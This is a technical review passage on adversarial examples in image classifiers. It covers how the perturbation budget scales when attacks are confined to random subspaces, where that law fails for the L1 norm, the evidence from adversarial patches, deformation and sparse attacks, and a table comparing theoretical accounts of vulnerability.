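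These signatures don't rule out a trace shared across attacks. A patch is easy to recognise because it covers a small square, but it could still flatten the spectrum as other attacks do. When given the estimated perturbation, Souri and colleagues' network also recognised nearly every clean image, so attacked images have something that clean ones lack. Random noise might leave the same evidence, but the test didn't include a class for images with random noise.

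Souri and colleagues found that attacks differ in which of the network's parameters they affect most. This result is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

The best evidence that different attacks follow a shared law comes from restricting the attacker. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) let the attacker choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. When m = d, this is an ordinary attack, and when m = 1, it is random noise whose sign and length the attacker chooses.

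If the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has L2 length r, the shortest one in the subspace has length of about

r · √(d/m).

If the boundary is flat, only the part of a step perpendicular to it brings the input closer to the boundary. A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space contains on average m/d of the squared length of that perpendicular direction, or about √(m/d) of its length. A step confined to the subspace must therefore be about √(d/m) times as long to reach the boundary.

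For linear classifiers, the theorem also bounds the error in this estimate. With ImageNet's 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, there is at least a 98% probability that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation between 9.2 and 11.0 times as long as r.

The theorem applies to a curved boundary only if the boundary is very flat. At every point of the boundary between two classes, a ball of some radius R must fit on each side and touch the boundary there. For a 1% subspace, R must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure R. They plotted slices of the boundary through the adversarial direction and one random direction, which looked nearly flat. Such slices would mostly miss the few strongly curved directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found, so real networks may well violate the condition.

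The estimate was still accurate. For four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perturbation needed in a subspace with 1% of the input dimensions was on average 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Results varied most on MNIST, where such a subspace has only about eight dimensions. Another subspace, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network classify a picture as a pineapple.

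### The law for other norms

The square root applies only to the L2 norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues derived the general law from a linear classifier with score w·x + b. In their setup, the attacker controls m randomly chosen inputs out of d and has an Lp budget of ε.

1. The most the attacker can change the score is ε‖w_V‖_q, where w_V contains the weights of the m inputs, 1/p + 1/q = 1, and ‖w‖_q = (|w₁|^q + … + |w_d|^q)^(1/q).
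2. The m inputs hold on average a fraction m/d of the sum inside the brackets. Therefore ‖w_V‖_q is about (m/d)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q.
3. The attack succeeds if the change is at least as large as the score, so it succeeds when

|w·x + b| ≤ ε · (m/d)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q.

The attacker's budget and the number of inputs matter only through ε(m/d)^(1/q).

In the earlier 784-pixel example, every weight was +0.1 or −0.1 and a typical score was 1.4. The table compares an attacker who controls all the pixels with one who controls a quarter of them.

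| Norm | q | Budget needed, 784 pixels | Budget needed, 196 pixels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2 | 1.4/2.8 = 0.5 | 1.4/1.4 = 1.0 | 2 times |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1.4/78.4 = 0.018 | 1.4/19.6 = 0.071 | 4 times |

The L-infinity attacker loses more because the cap applies to each pixel separately. Under an L2 budget, the attacker can change the remaining pixels more by using the others' share of the budget.

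Godfrey and colleagues tested the law with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They drew a new random subspace for each image, usually by picking at random which input values could change, and ran 16 steps of PGD inside it. With some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the full perturbation budget, so they adjusted the step size to suit the norm and, for L-infinity, the number of dimensions.

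The curves of success rate against ε for different subspace sizes were far apart, but they nearly coincided after ε was multiplied by (m/d)^(1/q). This happened for both L2 and L-infinity attacks on all three data sets. The success rate dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

### Where the law fails

For the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, q is infinite and (m/d)^(1/q) equals 1, so under the law the number of available pixels makes no difference. This holds when all the weights are equal, because every pixel is then as useful to the attacker as any other. In the 784-pixel example, the attacker needs an L1 budget of 14 in both cases.

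When weights are unequal, an L1 attacker does best by changing the pixel with the largest weight, which a small random subset will probably not contain. On MNIST, the curves for larger subspaces nearly coincided, but those for the smallest did not. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction that assumes normally distributed weights and compares the largest weight expected among m inputs with the largest among d. It predicts that an attacker limited to 8 of 784 pixels needs about twice the budget. The correction worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

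Some of the failure may come from the attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the L1 success rate fell at the largest budgets, which could not happen if PGD always found the best perturbation.

### Which theories predicted the law

Godfrey and colleagues compared their results with predictions they drew from earlier papers. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument gives the L-infinity version. The L2 version follows from Fawzi and colleagues' theorem and from *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis leads to the general law, but only after several steps that they did not carry out.

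Shafahi and colleagues' concentration bound suggests that attack success depends on a different quantity, ε · m^(1/2 − 1/min(2, p)), where m is the dimension of the subspace. For L2 and L-infinity the exponent is zero, so this quantity does not depend on m, although success in the experiments does. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this a contradiction, because the bound comes from a chain of inequalities and was not meant to predict exact success rates. The image-SVD theory makes no prediction here because it does not include the number of inputs an attacker controls.

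The law is good evidence that networks are nearly linear in most directions around an image. It doesn't explain why they are vulnerable, because it describes only how much a restriction adds to the distance to the boundary, not why that distance is small. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black and half-white images follows the same law, although it has no adversarial examples.

Another proposed law has the same limitation. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) found that the accuracy lost to an attack grows roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small. The exponent of ε was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its L2 version and PGD, across many networks, including one trained on randomly shuffled labels. For a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, it was between 1.8 and 2.5. Doubling a small ε therefore roughly doubles the accuracy lost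 to the first three attacks, but multiplies the loss from the least-likely-class attack by 3.5 to 5.7.

Their explanation is that some images always have nearly equal scores for the two leading classes, and doubling the budget is enough to misclassify about twice as many of them. They conclude that high dimension is not the cause of adversarial examples. This doesn't follow, because how fast the number of misclassified images grows also depends on the network's gradients, which high dimension may enlarge.

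### Why random subspaces can't test special ones

A random subspace contains about the same share of every direction, so an attack restricted to it measures only the classifier's average sensitivity across directions. For a linear classifier on ImageNet-sized images, an attacker restricted to a random one-dimensional subspace needs a perturbation about 388 times as long as the shortest one that works, which lies along the classifier's weights. The law's success in random subspaces is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of special subspaces.

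Godfrey and colleagues' design also removes any effect of directions that images share. They gave each image its own random subspace, so the results would be the same whether the images' gradients all pointed the same way or in different directions.

The law is still useful as a baseline, since an attack in a special subspace should need a smaller budget than the law predicts. Comparing that prediction with the budget for one perturbation used on all images would show whether the images share a direction.

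### Patches

Adversarial patches are hard for theories of small perturbations to explain because they change a few pixels by a large amount. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presents a method for producing a printable patch that makes a classifier report a chosen class in almost any scene. *Reversible Attack based on Local Visual Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) describes an earlier patch that fooled leading classifiers by changing 2% of an image's pixels.

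The linear account can explain patches better than Ong and colleagues suggest. Under the L-infinity law, an attacker who can change only 2% of the pixels needs 50 times the budget to match an ordinary attack on the whole image. Fifty times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is 200/255, which is within a pixel's range, so the patch would be about as powerful if the network stayed linear over such large changes. That assumption is doubtful, and the estimate treats the patch's pixels as typical. The linear account also doesn't explain why one patch works on many images, which requires the images to share sensitive patterns.

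Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, looked for shared patterns in 375 patches that hide people from YOLOv7-tiny, an object detector. They applied PCA to the patches, then rebuilt each one from the 64 leading directions. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, with each kind of patch partly covering the people in the image.

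| Patch | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Plain grey | 0.84 |
| Rebuilt by an autoencoder | 0.73 |
| Rebuilt from 64 PCA directions | 0.70 |
| Original adversarial patch | 0.57 |

Grey patches lower the score mainly by covering people. The original patches lowered it further, and the rebuilt patches kept about half of that extra drop. This is moderate evidence for a patch subspace, but the team tested the PCA directions on the same patches used to compute them and did not compare them with 64 random directions. The patches also came from only five combinations of training settings, and patches with the same settings affected the detector similarly, so some of the shared structure may come from how the team made them.

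Bayer and colleagues found that autoencoders and PCA scored similarly, and concluded that autoencoders offer no advantage. But their autoencoders compressed each patch to two numbers, while PCA kept 64, so the similar scores arguably favour the autoencoders.

A detector retrained on images with only one adversarial patch scored 0.93 against all 375 patches, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained without any adversarial patches. The retrained detector had probably learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, since the training patches always appeared on people and it scored only 0.89 on people without patches. Its higher score is therefore not clear evidence that the patches share a weakness.

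The study is evidence that adversarial patches against one detector share directions with each other. It doesn't test whether patches share directions with PGD or universal perturbations.

### Smooth deformations and sparse changes

The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) shifts each pixel slightly and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels' shifts. It sets no limit on the Lp norm of the change, so the scaling law doesn't apply directly, but the linear argument still can. If brightness rises by 50 levels from one pixel to the next, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the value by about 5 levels, slightly more than the usual ImageNet limit, whereas the same shift changes nothing where brightness is uniform.

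In a deformation attack, the attacker can't choose each pixel's change freely, because neighbouring pixels must move together and the edges in the picture determine how a shift changes them. A linear network would therefore require a larger L2 change from a deformation than from an ordinary attack, which is what Ong and colleagues observed. They took this as support for the image-SVD theory, but it doesn't distinguish that theory from linearity.

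Sparse attacks change only a few values. Given the L2 law, it is unsurprising that SimBA can succeed by changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values. On a linear network as easy to fool as CaffeNet, an attacker limited to that many values needs a perturbation with an L2 length of about 475 on the 0–255 scale, or about 12 brightness levels per value.

Sparse changes could also help to separate the linear account from the image-SVD theory. In a 32 × 32 colour channel, changing one pixel by 1 gives a perturbation with a largest singular value of 1, compared with about 0.35 for random noise of the same L2 length. The Davis–Kahan bound therefore allows the one-pixel change to rotate the singular vectors further than the noise, whichever pixel is changed. In the linear account, the effect depends heavily on the choice of pixel, because some pixels have much larger gradients than others. An experiment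 could compare equal changes to high-gradient and random pixels. Ong and colleagues list an attack that favours sparse changes, but report neither a slope nor a detection rate for it.

### Random noise

Noise is a useful control because a theory that explains why every attack works may also wrongly predict that noise works. The L2 law passes this test because, with m = 1, it predicts that random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by the factor of 388 calculated above.

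Some arguments from dimension do not hold across attack types. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* considers inputs that evenly fill a ball of radius 1, with a different class everywhere outside. A step of length ε in any fixed direction moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−dε²/8) of the inputs out of the ball, where d is the number of dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step 4% as long as a typical input would therefore fool the classifier almost every time, but random vectors of that relative length rarely fooled CaffeNet. The theorem is correct, but its assumption does not fit photographs, which do not fill a region evenly.

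The image-SVD theory has a similar difficulty, since strong noise also flattens the spectrum.

### The accounts compared

The table below compares the main accounts on the four facts given at the start and on the scaling law. "Predicted" means the fact follows from the account's own assumptions. "Compatible" means the account allows the fact but either needs a further assumption to explain it or doesn't address it. "Conflict" means the evidence contradicts the account in its original form. The row on amplified directions covers the singular vectors of Jacobians, which *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* used to construct attacks.

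| Account | Noise mostly fails | Attacks partly transfer | Universal perturbations exist | Very different attacks succeed | Scaling law in random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | Predicted: pockets fill little space | Conflict: enlarged perturbations transfer better | Conflict: scattered pockets share no offset | Conflict: one gradient step should miss | Conflict: needs a smooth boundary |
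| Shared curvature | Compatible: random directions are nearly flat | Compatible: if networks share curved directions | Predicted: boundaries bend towards many images | Compatible: doesn't address patches | Compatible: random subspaces mostly miss the curves |
| Local linearity | Predicted: random changes cancel | Compatible: if networks learn similar weights | Compatible: if images share gradients | Compatible: patches stretch linearity | Predicted: follows from adding up weights |
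| Boundary tilting | Predicted: noise barely moves along the tilt | Compatible: if the data cause similar tilts | Compatible: if images share the tilt | Compatible: the boundary is close | Compatible: if the boundary is nearly flat |
| Concentration of measure | Compatible: nearby errors can be hard to hit | Compatible: doesn't say where errors lie | Compatible: treats images separately | Compatible: guarantees nothing for photographs | Compatible: gives only a bound, of another form |
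| Dimpled manifold | Compatible: noise mostly misses the gradient | Compatible: left as an open problem | Compatible: if images share empty directions | Compatible: doesn't address patches | Compatible: if dents are shallow |
| High-dimensional class regions | Compatible: nearness doesn't fix direction | Compatible: gives no mechanism | Compatible: gives no shared direction | Compatible: wrong classes are close | Compatible: makes no prediction |
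| Image-SVD theory | Conflict: strong noise also flattens spectra | Compatible: networks receive the same image | Compatible: gives no shared direction | Compatible: slopes flatten, but deformation is untested | Compatible: makes no prediction |
| Shared gradient subspace | Predicted: noise mostly lies outside it | Compatible: if networks share the subspace | Predicted: one direction suits many images | Compatible: evidence is mostly from gradient attacks | Compatible: random subspaces can't test it |
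| Amplified directions | Predicted: noise mostly misses them | Compatible: if networks amplify similar patterns | Compatible: if images share them | Compatible: derivatives describe small changes | Compatible: if the Jacobian barely changes |
| Superposition | Predicted: random interference cancels | Predicted: similar data cause similar overlaps | Compatible: if images share overlaps | Compatible: tested mainly on gradient attacks | Compatible: makes no separate prediction |
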